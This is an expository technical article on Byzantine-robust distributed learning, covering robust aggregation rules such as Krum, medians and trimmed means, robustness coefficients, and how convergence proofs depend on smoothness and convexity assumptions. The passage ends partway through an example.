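# Byzantine-robust distributed learning: what its defences assume about convexity and smoothness, and what fails without those assumptions

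## What is a Byzantine-robust defence, and what do "convex" and "smooth" mean?

Byzantine-robust distributed learning is the study of how to train one machine-learning model on many computers when some of them may send false results. False results can come from an attacker who controls a machine, faulty hardware, software bugs or corrupted data, and the usual defences work without identifying the cause. Most defences change only the step of ordinary training in which a server averages what the machines send. Their guarantees are theorems that almost always assume the loss function is smooth, and sometimes that it is also convex.

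### Training with a server, and how one worker can spoil it

Training a model means choosing its parameters, a list w of numbers that can run to billions, to make a loss small. The loss measures how badly the model fits the data. Its gradient is a vector with one entry per parameter that points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a short step in the opposite direction lowers the loss. Gradient descent repeats such steps. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does the same but computes each gradient from a small random sample of the data, because using all the data at every step would take too much computation.

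In the distributed version, a server keeps the model and n workers keep the data. In each round, the server sends w to every worker, and each worker computes a gradient at w on its own data and sends it back. The server then averages the n gradients into a vector g and replaces w with w − γg, where γ is the step size. The workers may be machines in one data centre. In federated learning, they are people's phones and computers, and the data never leaves the device. Chen, Su and Xu (2017) point out in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* that outsiders can easily reprogram such devices.

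An honest worker follows this protocol, while a Byzantine worker may send anything. The term dates from 1982, when Lamport, Shostak and Pease posed the problem of generals who must agree on a plan although some are traitors. Learning researchers assume the worst case, in which the b Byzantine workers know the algorithm, the data and the honest workers' messages, and can coordinate. Chen and colleagues even let the set of Byzantine workers change from round to round. The server is assumed to be trustworthy. The goal is to minimise F, the average loss of the honest workers alone, because the data on a Byzantine worker may be worthless, as Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026) explain in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*.

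Suppose five workers train a model with one parameter. Four are honest and send the gradients 1.6, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.3, whose mean is 2.0. If the fifth sends −18, the average of all five is −2.0, so the model takes a step of the right length in the wrong direction. The fifth worker can make the average any number U by sending 5U − 8. But the median of the five numbers stays between 2.0 and 2.1 whatever the fifth worker sends.

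Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) prove in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that if the server combines the gradients with any fixed non-zero weights, one Byzantine worker can make the result equal any vector it likes. The worker subtracts the others' weighted gradients from its target vector, divides by its own weight, and sends the result. According to Chen and colleagues, averaging a random subset of the gradients does not help either, because the attacker in their model also knows the server's random choices.

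### Rules that replace the average

A robust aggregation rule takes the same n vectors that averaging would and returns one vector that stays near the honest workers' mean even when some inputs are false. Four such rules are common in the literature.

The coordinate-wise median takes, for each parameter separately, the median of the n values the workers sent. The result may not be a vector that any worker sent. For example, the coordinate-wise median of (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1) is (0,0,0), while their mean is (1/3,1/3,1/3). The median can therefore be a poor estimate of the mean even when every worker is honest.

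The coordinate-wise trimmed mean also treats each parameter separately, dropping the largest and smallest β fraction of the values and averaging the rest. Yin, Chen and colleagues analyse gradient descent with both coordinate-wise rules in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018). The server has to choose β, and trimming protects it only if β is at least the Byzantine fraction.

The geometric median is the point with the smallest sum of distances to all n vectors. It is robust because every vector pulls on it with the same force, however far away the vector lies. Minimizing the sum of squared distances would instead give the average, where a vector's pull grows with its distance. The geometric median has no closed formula, but *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui, 2019) approximates it with a few rounds of weighted averaging, which take three times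 as much communication as a plain average. The paper applies it to the workers' updated models instead of their gradients.

For each of the n vectors, Krum adds up the squared distances to the n − b − 2 nearest others, and it returns the vector with the lowest total. If it summed the squared distances to all the others instead, two Byzantine workers could collude to control the result. One would send a distant vector to shift the average of all n, and the other would send that average, which Krum would select because it has the smallest sum of squared distances. Krum needs more than 2b + 2 workers, and it compares every pair of vectors, which takes a lot of computation when n is large.

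On the five numbers above, with one Byzantine worker, the rules return the following.

| Rule | Fifth worker sends −18 | Fifth worker sends 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | −2.0 | 201.6 |
| Median (in one dimension the coordinate-wise and geometric medians agree) | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Trimmed mean, one value dropped at each end | 1.9 | 2.13 |
| Krum | 2.1 | 2.1 |

These rules fail once half the workers are Byzantine, because the server can't tell which half is honest. With fewer Byzantine workers, the rules limit the damage but don't eliminate it. For example, a Byzantine fifth worker that sends 1.6, the same value as an honest worker, still pulls the trimmed mean down to 1.9, and no test on a single round would catch it. Yin and colleagues warn that such moderate values are hard to detect and can still greatly reduce accuracy. How far a rule's output can stray depends on how spread out the honest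 inputs are, and theorists express this relationship with a factor called the robustness coefficient, κ.

### Smooth, convex and some weaker conditions

How much a nearly correct gradient helps the server depends on the shape of F. The theorems describe that shape with a few properties, all of which can be illustrated with functions of one or two variables.

A function F is *L-smooth* if its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved, that is, if ‖∇F(w) − ∇F(v)‖ ≤ L‖w − v‖ for all w and v. For example, x² has gradient 2x, so it is smooth with L = 2. The function |x| is not smooth, because its gradient jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. The function x⁴ is not smooth either. Its gradient, 4x³, has no jumps, but it changes faster as x moves away from zero, so no single L works for every x. The word is stricter here than in ordinary calculus, where x⁴ counts as smooth.

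A function is *convex* if the graph between any two of its points stays on or below the straight line joining them. For example, |x| is convex, but cos x is not, because its peak at 0 rises above the line joining its points at −π/2 and π/2. A convex function has no valleys other than the lowest one, so a method that keeps going downhill cannot get stuck in a higher one.

Convexity and smoothness are independent properties. The function |x| is convex but not smooth, cos x is smooth (with L = 1) but not convex, x² is both, and the W-shaped function ||x| − 1| is neither. A theorem that assumes one property therefore does not necessarily assume the other.

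*Strong convexity* is a stricter condition than convexity. A μ-strongly convex function curves upward at least as fast as a quadratic of curvature μ, meaning that F(v) ≥ F(w) + ⟨∇F(w), v − w⟩ + (μ/2)‖v − w‖². Such a function has exactly one minimum. The function x² is strongly convex with μ = 2, while x⁴ is convex but too flat at the bottom to be strongly convex. A strongly convex function need not be smooth, as x² + |x| shows. If a function is both strongly convex and smooth, the ratio L/μ is its condition number. For x² + 100y² this ratio is 100, and the graph is a long, narrow trough in which gradient descent tends to zigzag.

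A *stationary point* of a function is a point where its gradient is zero. For example, x² has one at 0, and eˣ has none. A stationary point can be a minimum, a maximum or a *saddle point*, from which the function falls in some directions and rises in others. The origin is a saddle point of x² − y² and the minimum of x² + y².

The *Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition* gives many of the benefits of strong convexity without requiring convexity. It requires that ‖∇F(w)‖² ≥ 2μ(F(w) − F\*), where F\* is the lowest loss, so the gradient can be small only where the loss is nearly optimal. Every stationary point is therefore a global minimum, because F(w) must equal F\* wherever the gradient is zero. *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition* (Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt, 2016) shows that every μ-strongly convex function satisfies PL with the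 same μ, and gives x² + 3sin²(x) as a non-convex function that satisfies it with μ = 1/32. The function cos x does not satisfy PL, because its gradient is zero at x = 0, where the function is at its maximum. A PL function can also have many minima. For example, f(x, y) = x² is lowest at every point on the line x = 0.

### Where neural networks stand

A neural network passes its input through layers, each of which multiplies by adjustable weights and usually applies a simple nonlinear function. The smallest two-layer network without the nonlinear function multiplies its input by a weight u and then by a weight v. If it is trained on a single example with input 1 and target 1, its squared loss is (uv − 1)². Even this loss lacks most of the properties above.

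The loss is zero at (1, 1) and at (−1, −1) but 1 at the origin, halfway between them, so it is not convex. It falls if u and v move away from zero with the same sign and rises if they do so with opposite signs, so the origin is a saddle point and PL fails. Along the line u = v, the loss is a polynomial of degree four, so the gradient's rate of change is unbounded and no global L exists. Larger networks behave similarly. *Recent Advances in Non-convex Smoothness Conditions* (2024) proves that the gradient is only locally Lipschitz for linear networks of arbitrary depth, meaning that a constant L exists around each point but no single L holds for all points.

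Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, argue that once a network has more parameters than its data impose constraints, the loss is generally not convex even near a minimum, where training ends. In the toy case, the minima are the points with uv = 1, which form a curve. Every neighbourhood of a minimum, however small, contains other minima. A straight line between two neighbouring minima leaves the curve, and the loss is above zero between its endpoints, so the loss is not convex there.

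They propose replacing convexity with a local form of PL, which requires the squared gradient to be at least a constant times the loss on some region. The toy network satisfies this condition except near the origin, because its squared gradient is exactly 4(u² + v²) times its loss. Liu and colleagues show that sufficiently wide networks satisfy it in a ball around their starting point, which is enough for gradient descent to reach zero loss. *A Local Polyak-Lojasiewicz and Descent Lemma of Gradient Descent* (2025) derives local PL and smoothness constants for two-layer linear networks, and these constants depend on the current weights.

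This helps less than the word "PL" in a theorem suggests. Liu and colleagues assume a smooth network, and they concede that the largest models train on so much data that an exact fit may not exist. *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* (2020) proves that, for shallow ReLU networks with only slightly more units than they need, PL fails even near differentiable global minima. The theorems of Ruan and colleagues that use PL require it at every w. Typical deep networks do not meet this requirement because they have stationary points where the loss is above its minimum.

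ReLU units can also make the loss non-smooth. A ReLU unit returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, so its graph has a kink at zero. *Why Smooth Stability Assumptions Fail for ReLU Learning* (2025) considers a single unit with weight w and offset b, under squared loss, on one example with non-zero input x and non-zero target y. The gradient is zero where wx + b is negative, but close to −y(x, 1) where wx + b is just above zero. Two parameter settings can therefore be arbitrarily close and still have gradients a fixed distance apart, which no finite L permits. The loss can still be smooth in a small region away from such boundaries.

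In practice the software sets the derivative at the kink to 0, as the textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) notes. A random starting point will rarely put a unit exactly on its kink, but training moves towards points where the smoothness assumption fails. *The Multilinear Structure of ReLU Networks* (2017) shows that for networks with ReLU units and the hinge loss (a loss made of straight pieces), the minima lie on kinks, apart from trivial cases. Other units, such as softplus, a rounded version of ReLU, avoid the kinks, and some theory still requires such units. *Convergence Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Neural Networks via Generalized Lipschitz Smoothness* (2026), for example, replaces the single constant L with a weaker condition but still assumes smooth units. Rounding the kinks does not stop gradients from growing as they do in the toy network.

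### Noise, heterogeneity and what counts as success

If all honest workers sent the same vector, the server could easily defend itself by using the vector the majority sent. But honest workers' vectors differ for two reasons, and the theorems bound the difference due to each.

*Gradient noise* comes from sampling. A worker that draws a few data points gets its true gradient only on average, and σ² bounds the variance around it. Quadrupling the sample size only halves the typical deviation. Whether a finite σ² exists also depends on the model. *Global Convergence and Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) gives a counterexample, a one-dimensional linear recurrent network (one that reads a sequence step by step) with two weights. Its gradient variance grows without bound as one of the weights grows, and its gradient is not globally Lipschitz either.

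*Heterogeneity* is the difference between honest workers' gradients that remains when every worker uses all its data, because the workers hold different data. The usual assumption is that these gradients differ from their mean ∇F(w), in average squared distance, by at most G² + B²‖∇F(w)‖². If two workers have losses (x − 1)² and (x + 1)², which are minimised at different points, their gradients are always 2 away from the mean, so the bound holds with G² = 4 and B = 0. If the losses are x² and 3x², both are minimised at 0, and the gradients 2x and 6x are each 2|x| away from the mean 4x. The bound then holds with G = 0 and B = 1/2, but no constant G is enough without the B term, because the difference grows with |x|. Early analyses avoided this issue by assuming that all workers' data came from the same distribution, which Ruan and colleagues call rare in federated learning.

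A defence must guarantee accuracy as well as immunity to Byzantine workers. As Yin and colleagues remark, a server that ignores every message and always returns zero is immune, but it learns nothing. The kind of accuracy a defence can guarantee depends on the assumptions.

For convex losses, Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li (2018), in *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent*, guarantee a loss within ε of the lowest possible. For strongly convex losses, Chen and colleagues bound the distance between the learned parameters and the unique best ones. Neither guarantee is realistic for non-convex losses in general, because finding the lowest point can be computationally intractable. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums*, therefore require only that the expected squared gradient norm ‖∇F(w)‖² be at most ε at the parameters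 the server returns. The non-convex guarantee of Ruan and colleagues is weaker still, because it bounds only the average of this quantity over all training rounds, so the gradient can be large in any one round, including the last.

With PL or strong convexity, the gap to the best loss is at most ‖∇F(w)‖²/(2μ), so a small gradient limits the gap. The limit is looser when μ is small: a gradient of length 0.1 with μ = 0.01 allows a gap of up to 0.5. Without such a condition, a small gradient does not limit the gap. The toy network has gradient zero at the origin, where it outputs 0 for every input, and a defence that left it there would satisfy the definition of Farhadkhani and colleagues for every ε. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) aims to stop attacks that exploit this weakness.

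## Why are most defences built around stochastic gradient descent?

In each round of SGD, all honest workers estimate the same gradient, that of the loss at the model the server has just sent. The server can therefore defend against Byzantine workers without using any details of the model or the data. It only has to estimate the mean of a set of vectors when a few of them are false, a problem statisticians were already studying in the 1960s.

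### What robust averaging needs from the training method

State machine replication, an older protection against Byzantine machines in distributed computing, has every machine carry out the same operations. Blanchard and colleagues explain why it suits training badly. If all the workers process the same data, n machines do the work of one. If each worker processes its own data and the workers then agree on an update, they cannot tell whether a proposed update was computed from real data.

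Robust aggregation avoids this choice because it needs honest messages to be close together rather than identical. The workers can therefore split the data between them, and the server can still tell roughly where the honest vectors lie. The workers must also share a common model and send messages that can be averaged.

Honest workers that don't share a common model can send conflicting gradients even if they hold the same data. Suppose two workers both have the loss x², but one computes its gradient at x = 1 and the other at x = −1. They send 2 and −2, and no rule can tell from these numbers that both are honest. Workers' models can differ like this when they run at their own pace or take several steps before reporting. Blanchard and colleagues assume synchronous rounds, and they leave open how to tolerate slow workers and Byzantine workers together.

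A server can average gradients whatever the shape of the losses, because the gradient of an average loss is the average of the gradients. But the average of trained models need not minimise the average loss. For example, in the two-weight network with loss (uv − 1)², the models (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both have zero loss, but their exact average, (0, 0), has a loss of 1.

Closeness matters because a Byzantine worker can hide a harmful vector among honest ones that are widely spread. Most of the theory below consists of measuring this spread and working out how much damage it allows. Defences that check the workers' computations instead of averaging their vectors don't need closeness, but checking takes extra work.

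### Krum and the first convergence proof

According to *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026), Krum was the first aggregation rule with a proof of resilience. Blanchard and colleagues also considered searching for the n − b vectors that lie closest together, but the number of subsets to compare grows very quickly with n. With n = 100 workers, b = 30 of them Byzantine, there are about 3 × 10²⁵ subsets. Krum's running time grows only in proportion to n² and to the number of parameters.

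The paper also defines what a rule has to achieve. Suppose that the honest vectors are independent draws from one distribution whose mean is the true gradient g, and that the Byzantine vectors may depend on them in any way. A rule with output R is *(α, f)-Byzantine resilient*, where f is the authors' letter for b, if it meets two conditions for some angle α below 90°:

- ⟨E[R], g⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α)‖g‖² > 0, where E denotes the average over the random draws.
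- For r = 2, 3 and 4, the average of ‖R‖ʳ is at most a fixed combination of the honest gradients' own moments, of the same total order r.

The first condition means that the server's step goes downhill on average. This is not enough, because a rule could have the right average and still occasionally return an enormous vector in a random direction. The second condition excludes such rules by limiting the size of R relative to the size of honest gradients.

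The difficult case in Krum's proof is when Krum selects a Byzantine vector. That vector's score must be no higher than any honest vector's, so it is enough to show that honest vectors have small scores. An honest vector's score covers its n − b − 2 nearest neighbours, some of which may be Byzantine, and leaves out the other b + 1 vectors. Since only b workers are Byzantine, at least one of the vectors left out is honest, and every Byzantine neighbour is at least as close as that one. Distances between honest vectors therefore bound the whole score, which in turn bounds the distance between the selected vector and g.

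This argument works only if the honest vectors are close together compared with the length of the gradient. If σ² is the variance of an honest gradient, Blanchard and colleagues prove that Krum is resilient when 2b + 2 < n and η(n, b) · σ < ‖g‖, where

η(n, b)² = 2 · [n − b + (b(n − b − 2) + b²(n − b − 1)) / (n − 2b − 2)].

The angle then satisfies sin α = ησ/‖g‖. For n = 20 and b = 3, η is about 8.1, so the noise must be below 12% of the gradient's length. If the gradient from a single data point typically deviates from g by ten times the length of g, each worker needs more than 6,500 data points per step. The gradient shrinks as training approaches a stationary point, and each time its length halves, each worker needs four times as many data points. Researchers have since tested this requirement on real networks.

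Part of the requirement comes from the proof. Even with no attackers (b = 0), the formula gives η = √(2n), or 6.3 for 20 workers, because the proof adds up the possible errors of every worker that Krum might select. Blanchard and colleagues left open whether a smaller factor would be enough.

Krum's convergence proof uses most of the conditions that Léon Bottou used for ordinary SGD in 1998. The loss must be non-negative and three times continuously differentiable. The step sizes must add up to infinity while their squares have a finite sum, as with steps of 1/t. Honest workers' gradients must equal the true gradient on average, and their moments up to the fourth may grow only at a limited rate as the parameters grow. Krum's noise condition must hold at every w. Far from the origin, the gradient must be nonzero and point roughly away from the origin, so that a descent step moves the parameters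 back toward it. Under these conditions, the gradient ∇F(w) converges to zero with probability one.

This list includes neither convexity nor a global constant L, but the condition on distant parameters partly replaces both. The authors describe it as the loss being "convex enough" far out, and it keeps the parameters in a bounded region, where continuous derivatives are bounded. But even the two-weight network violates the condition. At the point (0, v), the gradient of (uv − 1)² is (−2v, 0), perpendicular to the parameter vector however large v is.

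The noise condition is also hard to reconcile with the conclusion, because it can hold at a stationary point only if the noise there is zero. Blanchard and colleagues therefore interpret their theorem as the weaker claim that the parameters reach a region where the gradient's norm is at most ησ, and where Byzantine workers can use the noise to bias the server's choice.

### A number for robustness

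Byzantine resilience in this sense applies only when all honest workers draw from one distribution, which rules out heterogeneous data. It also mixes up the quality of the rule with the quality of the gradients, because Krum passes or fails depending on how noisy the workers are. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, separated the two. They call a rule A *(b, κ)-robust* if, for all vectors x₁, …, xₙ and every subset S of n − b of them,

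‖A(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ · (average of ‖xᵢ − x̄_S‖² over i in S),

where x̄_S is the mean of the vectors in S. The inequality has to hold for every subset because the server does not know which one is honest. No probability distribution, loss function or gradient appears in the definition.

In the five-worker example, the honest values lie at an average squared distance of 0.065 from their mean, 2.0. When the fifth worker sends 1,000, the trimmed mean returns 2.13, a squared error of about 0.018, so the ratio of squared error to average squared distance is 0.27. Bareilles and colleagues define the robustness coefficient as the largest value of this ratio over all inputs and all choices of S. Any larger number is also a valid κ.

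No rule can make κ arbitrarily small. Suppose that b = 3 and that 17 of 20 workers send 0 while three send 1. If the 17 are the honest ones, the right-hand side of the inequality is zero, so the rule must return exactly 0. But the three workers that sent 1 may also be honest, with three of the others Byzantine. The rule receives the same inputs in this case, so it still returns 0. The honest mean is now 3/17, which makes the squared error (3/17)², while the honest spread is (3/17) · (14/17). κ must therefore be at least their ratio, 3/14. Allouah and colleagues use the same argument for any n and b to show that κ ≥ b/(n − 2b), and that no finite κ exists once half the workers are Byzantine.

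The argument also implies that every rule with a finite κ has to ignore the three workers that sent 1, even if they are honest and hold unusual data.

### How good the known rules are

*From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2026) comes closest to this limit with a rule based on an estimator that Peter Huber proposed in 1964. The server starts from a guess y and measures the distance from y to each of the n vectors xᵢ. It takes the 2b-th largest distance as a threshold and shortens every longer difference xᵢ − y to that length. It then adds up the differences, divides by n − b, moves y by the result, and repeats. A distant vector therefore moves y no further than a vector at the threshold could. Each repetition multiplies the weight of the initial error by 2b/(n − b), which is 0.35 for n = 20 and b = 3, so about 0.003% of the initial squared error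 remains after ten repetitions. With further repetitions, κ approaches 2b/(n − 3b) if fewer than a third of the workers are Byzantine.

The table gives the proven coefficients for 20 workers, three of them Byzantine. The values for the trimmed mean, the medians and Krum follow the proofs of Allouah and colleagues. Gaucher and colleagues print the formulas for the trimmed mean and Krum with 6b instead of b inside the brackets, which would make the values larger. The table uses a slightly adapted version of Krum that ignores the b farthest vectors instead of b + 1. Farhadkhani and colleagues introduced this change, which raises the number of Byzantine workers Krum can tolerate from just under (n − 2)/2 to just under n/2.

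| Rule | Proven κ | n = 20, b = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for any rule | b/(n − 2b) | 0.21 |
| Huber-type rule | 2b/(n − 3b) | 0.55 |
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | 6b/(n − 2b) · (1 + b/(n − 2b)) | 1.56 |
| MultiKrum, averaging n − b vectors | (√(n − 2b) + √(2b) + b/√(n − b))² / (n − 2b) | 3.42 |
| Geometric median, coordinate-wise median | 4 · (1 + b/(n − 2b))² | 5.90 |
| Krum | 6 · (1 + b/(n − 2b)) | 7.29 |

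The difference between the rules is largest when attackers are rare. As b/n goes to zero, the coefficients of the Huber-type rule and the trimmed mean also go to zero, while those of the medians approach 4 and Krum's approaches 6. Krum returns one worker's vector, so it keeps that worker's deviation from the mean even if nobody attacks.

All of these values except the limit are upper bounds, so the true order of the rules may differ from the order in the table. Bareilles and colleagues refute Allouah and colleagues' claim that their analysis is tight. They lower Krum's factor of 6 to (1 + √2)², or about 5.83, which lowers the value in the last row to 7.08. They also construct inputs on which Krum's ratio reaches 1.13, so its true coefficient lies between 1.13 and 7.08.

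Practitioners usually prefer a version called MultiKrum, which averages the m vectors with the lowest Krum scores. Bareilles and colleagues present their bound as the first proof that MultiKrum is robust, although Farhadkhani and colleagues showed in 2022 that an adapted version meets an earlier criterion of their own. In this example, the new bounds place MultiKrum's coefficient between 0.86 and 3.42. That range overlaps with Krum's, so the theory does not yet prove that MultiKrum is better here, though it has done better in several experiments.

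The definition is also weak in high dimensions because it measures spread by adding up the variances of all the parameters. A million parameters with variance 1 each give a spread of a million, so a rule with κ = 1 could be off by 1,000 in Euclidean distance, and the whole error could lie in one direction. Gaucher and colleagues point out that some estimators have errors that do not grow with the dimension, and that their own analysis extends to these estimators. Those that use the spectrum of the data take more computation as the number of parameters grows, which is a serious drawback for large networks.

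Some defences fall outside the definition. Ruan and colleagues mention methods that give each worker a trust score and typically require the server to have a clean dataset.

### Mixing the vectors first

Allouah and colleagues also found a way to improve a weak rule without replacing it. In *nearest-neighbour mixing*, the server replaces each vector with the average of its n − b nearest vectors, including itself, and then applies the rule to the results. In the five-worker example with a false value of −18, each honest value becomes the average of the four honest values, 2.0. The false value becomes the average of −18, 1.6, 2.0 and 2.1, which is about −3.1. The median of the new values is 2.0, the same as the honest mean.

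Mixing helps because it brings honest vectors closer together while changing their average only a little. Allouah and colleagues prove that it turns a rule with coefficient κ into one with coefficient at most 8b/(n − b) · (κ + 1). If κ is a constant, as it roughly is for Krum and the medians when b/n is small, the new coefficient is proportional to b/n, as the lower limit is.

With a realistic number of attackers, this bound often doesn't help. For Krum with 20 workers, it lowers the proven coefficient from 6.3 to 3.1 when one worker is Byzantine, but raises it from 7.3 to 11.7 when three are. The experiments suggest the bound is too pessimistic. Allouah and colleagues used 17 workers, four of them Byzantine, to train a network to recognise handwritten digits, with very different data on each worker. They tried five attacks and recorded the best accuracy each defence reached during training.

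| Rule | Worst accuracy over five attacks | With mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10% | 70% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19% | 75% |
| Trimmed mean | 27% | 79% |
| Geometric median | 58% | 75% |

Guessing gives about 10% accuracy, and training without Byzantine workers gave 98%. For Krum at these numbers, the proven coefficient is almost three times as large with mixing as without it, yet mixing raised accuracy from roughly the level of guessing to that of a usable model. Allouah and colleagues suspect that an average-case analysis, rather than a worst-case one, would explain the improvement. The experiment tested five attacks, which do not cover the worst case, so it cannot show that mixing is as safe as these results suggest.

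### From a robust mean to an inexact gradient

A robust mean is useful only if the optimiser can work with it. Gaucher and colleagues connect the mean to the optimiser with a short lemma. Let Fᵢ be the loss of honest worker i, and suppose for now that each honest worker sends its exact gradient ∇Fᵢ(w). The server applies a (b, κ)-robust rule and obtains a vector R.

The definition of robustness holds for every subset of n − b vectors, so it holds for the honest ones. Their mean is ∇F(w), because F is the average of the honest losses. Therefore

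‖R − ∇F(w)‖² ≤ κ · (average of ‖∇Fᵢ(w) − ∇F(w)‖² over the honest workers).

The average on the right is the quantity that the heterogeneity assumption limits to G² + B²‖∇F(w)‖². Substituting this gives

‖R − ∇F(w)‖² ≤ κG² + κB²‖∇F(w)‖².

The server thus has an *inexact gradient*, a gradient known only up to an error of bounded size. One part of the error, κG², is absolute, and the other grows with the true gradient. The problem no longer involves the workers, the attackers or the aggregation rule, only three numbers. Optimisation researchers had already studied gradient descent with such errors for other reasons, so Gaucher and colleagues can apply the existing theorems directly, including some for accelerated methods.

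The absolute part matters most near the end of training. With G² = 4, B = 0 and the Huber-type rule for n = 20 and b = 3, R can differ from the true gradient by up to 1.48. A small enough step against R still lowers the loss while the true gradient is longer than 1.48, but once it is shorter, Byzantine workers may be able to make the step raise the loss.

The relative part can prevent progress at every step. If κB² is 1 or more, the bound allows R to be zero everywhere, so it cannot be used to prove progress. For the losses x² and 3x², B is 1/2. With the coefficients in the table, κB² is then 0.14 for the Huber-type rule and 0.39 for the trimmed mean, but 1.5 for the geometric median and 1.8 for Krum. The proofs therefore cover training with the Huber-type rule and the trimmed mean but not with the medians or Krum, although those might still work in practice.

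Sampling adds a third source of error. When workers compute their gradients from random samples, noise as well as heterogeneity spreads out the honest vectors, and the expected squared distance between R and the honest mean is at most κ(σ² + G² + B²‖∇F(w)‖²). In ordinary SGD the noise averages out over many rounds, but Byzantine workers can exploit it to push in the same direction every round. The server can limit this damage by using each worker's past messages, which requires it to know which worker sent each message. Gaucher and colleagues note that the server needs these identities to achieve the best possible error when gradients are noisy, but does not need them when gradients are exact.

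The derivation uses neither convexity nor smoothness, because it compares vectors at a single point w and both properties concern how F changes from one point to another. They enter only when the optimiser's proof has to show that a step lowered the loss. The same definition of robustness therefore serves Allouah and colleagues, who assume only smoothness of the loss; Ruan and colleagues, who add PL for some of their results; and Gaucher and colleagues, who assume strong convexity.

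The lemma depends on the heterogeneity assumption, however, and the shape of the losses affects whether that assumption holds. For a μ-strongly convex F whose workers have L-smooth losses, Gaucher and colleagues cite a worst-case bound of B² ≤ 2(L/μ − 1), which allows B² to be as large as 198 when the condition number is 100. At that value, even a rule with the smallest possible κ, b/(n − 2b), would satisfy κB² < 1 only if fewer than one worker in 200 were Byzantine.

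For non-convex losses, there may be no finite bound. Suppose half the honest workers train the two-weight network on the target 1 and the other half on −1, so their losses are (uv − 1)² and (uv + 1)². At the point (0, v), their gradients are (−2v, 0) and (2v, 0), which average to zero. The B term is therefore zero, but each gradient's squared distance from the mean is 4v², which exceeds any fixed G² once v is large enough. The lemma still holds for this network in any bounded region, but its constants grow with the size of the region.

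## What does smoothness do in the proofs?

The lemma in the last section bounds the error of the server's vector at a single point w. A convergence proof also has to bound the loss after the server steps away from w. If the loss is L-smooth, then after a short step it can't be much higher than its linear approximation at w. The basic proof uses smoothness only for this and never uses convexity.

### One step along an inexact gradient

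Suppose the server moves from w to v. If the gradient stayed constant along the way, the loss would change by exactly ⟨∇F(w), v − w⟩. The gradient of an L-smooth loss can change, but after a fraction s of the move it has changed by at most Ls‖v − w‖. Adding up these changes from s = 0 to s = 1 gives

F(v) ≤ F(w) + ⟨∇F(w), v − w⟩ + (L/2)‖v − w‖².

The server steps to v = w − γR, where R is the output of its aggregation rule. Substituting this gives

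F(v) ≤ F(w) − γ⟨∇F(w), R⟩ + (Lγ²/2)‖R‖².

If γ is at most 1/L, the last term is at most (γ/2)‖R‖². Let e = R − ∇F(w) be the error of the server's vector. Since ‖e‖² = ‖R‖² − 2⟨∇F(w), R⟩ + ‖∇F(w)‖², the inequality becomes

F(v) ≤ F(w) − (γ/2)‖∇F(w)‖² + (γ/2)‖e‖².

The loss therefore falls whenever the error is shorter than the gradient. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) derives its convergence results from this inequality, and Ruan and colleagues use a version with slightly different constants.

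The proof uses smoothness in the first inequality, which also limits the step size, and the rest is algebra. For x², where L = 2, a step with γ = 1/2 along the exact gradient reaches the minimum. With γ = 1, the model moves from x to −x and the loss is unchanged, and any larger γ raises the loss. A loss with no global L, such as that of the two-weight network, has no step size that is safe everywhere.

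Convexity would not help with this argument, which needs an upper bound on F(v). Convexity gives a lower bound, because it implies that the loss lies on or above its tangents.

### Adding up the steps

The lemma bounds ‖e‖² by κG² + κB²‖∇F(w)‖² when workers send exact gradients. With this bound, each step satisfies

F(v) ≤ F(w) − (γ/2)(1 − κB²)‖∇F(w)‖² + (γ/2)κG².

Now add up this inequality over T steps. The loss after each step cancels against the loss before the next one, so only the first and last losses remain. Their difference is at most Δ, the initial gap to the lowest loss. If κB² is below 1, dividing by (γ/2)(1 − κB²)T gives

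average of ‖∇F(w)‖² ≤ 2Δ / (γT(1 − κB²)) + κG² / (1 − κB²).

The first term shrinks with training, and the second is an error floor. For κ = 0.5, G = 0.2 and B = 0, the floor is 0.02, which corresponds to a gradient norm of about 0.14. If the initial gap is 1 and L is 10, the server can use γ = 0.1, and the first term falls to 0.02 after 1,000 rounds. Further training can at most halve the bound. With B = 1, both terms double.

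Neither L nor γ appears in the floor, so smoothness affects how fast the server can reach the floor but not how low it is. Shorter steps don't lower the floor, because they reduce the progress and the damage in the same proportion.

The bound applies to an average over rounds, but the server has to return one model. A common solution, used in *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (Li, Liu and Yi, 2026), is to return the model from a randomly chosen round. The expected squared gradient of that model equals the average in the bound.

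### What changes when gradients are noisy

If workers compute gradients from samples, even the mean of the honest workers' gradients differs from the true gradient. This sampling error has a random direction, so it averages to zero in the term γ⟨∇F(w), R⟩ and remains only in the term with γ², which the server can make negligible by taking small steps.

The difference between R and the honest mean does not average out, because Byzantine workers can keep pushing R the same way. Ruan and colleagues work out the consequences for smooth non-convex losses. With steps proportional to 1/√T, the bound on the average squared gradient falls at a rate of 1/√T towards a floor. For small steps this floor is close to

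κ(σ² + G²) / (1 − κB²).

In the example above, a noise level of σ = 2 raises the floor from 0.02 to 2.02. The workers could reduce σ² by using more data for each gradient, but they would need a hundred times as much to cut the noise's contribution from 2 to 0.02.

### Why the server needs a memory

No aggregation rule that uses only information from the current round can remove this floor. Suppose 100 workers train a single parameter w in each of two scenarios.

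- All the workers are honest. A rare kind of data point makes each worker's gradient w − 100 with probability 1%, and otherwise the gradient is w. The true gradient is therefore w − 1, and the loss is lowest at w = 1.
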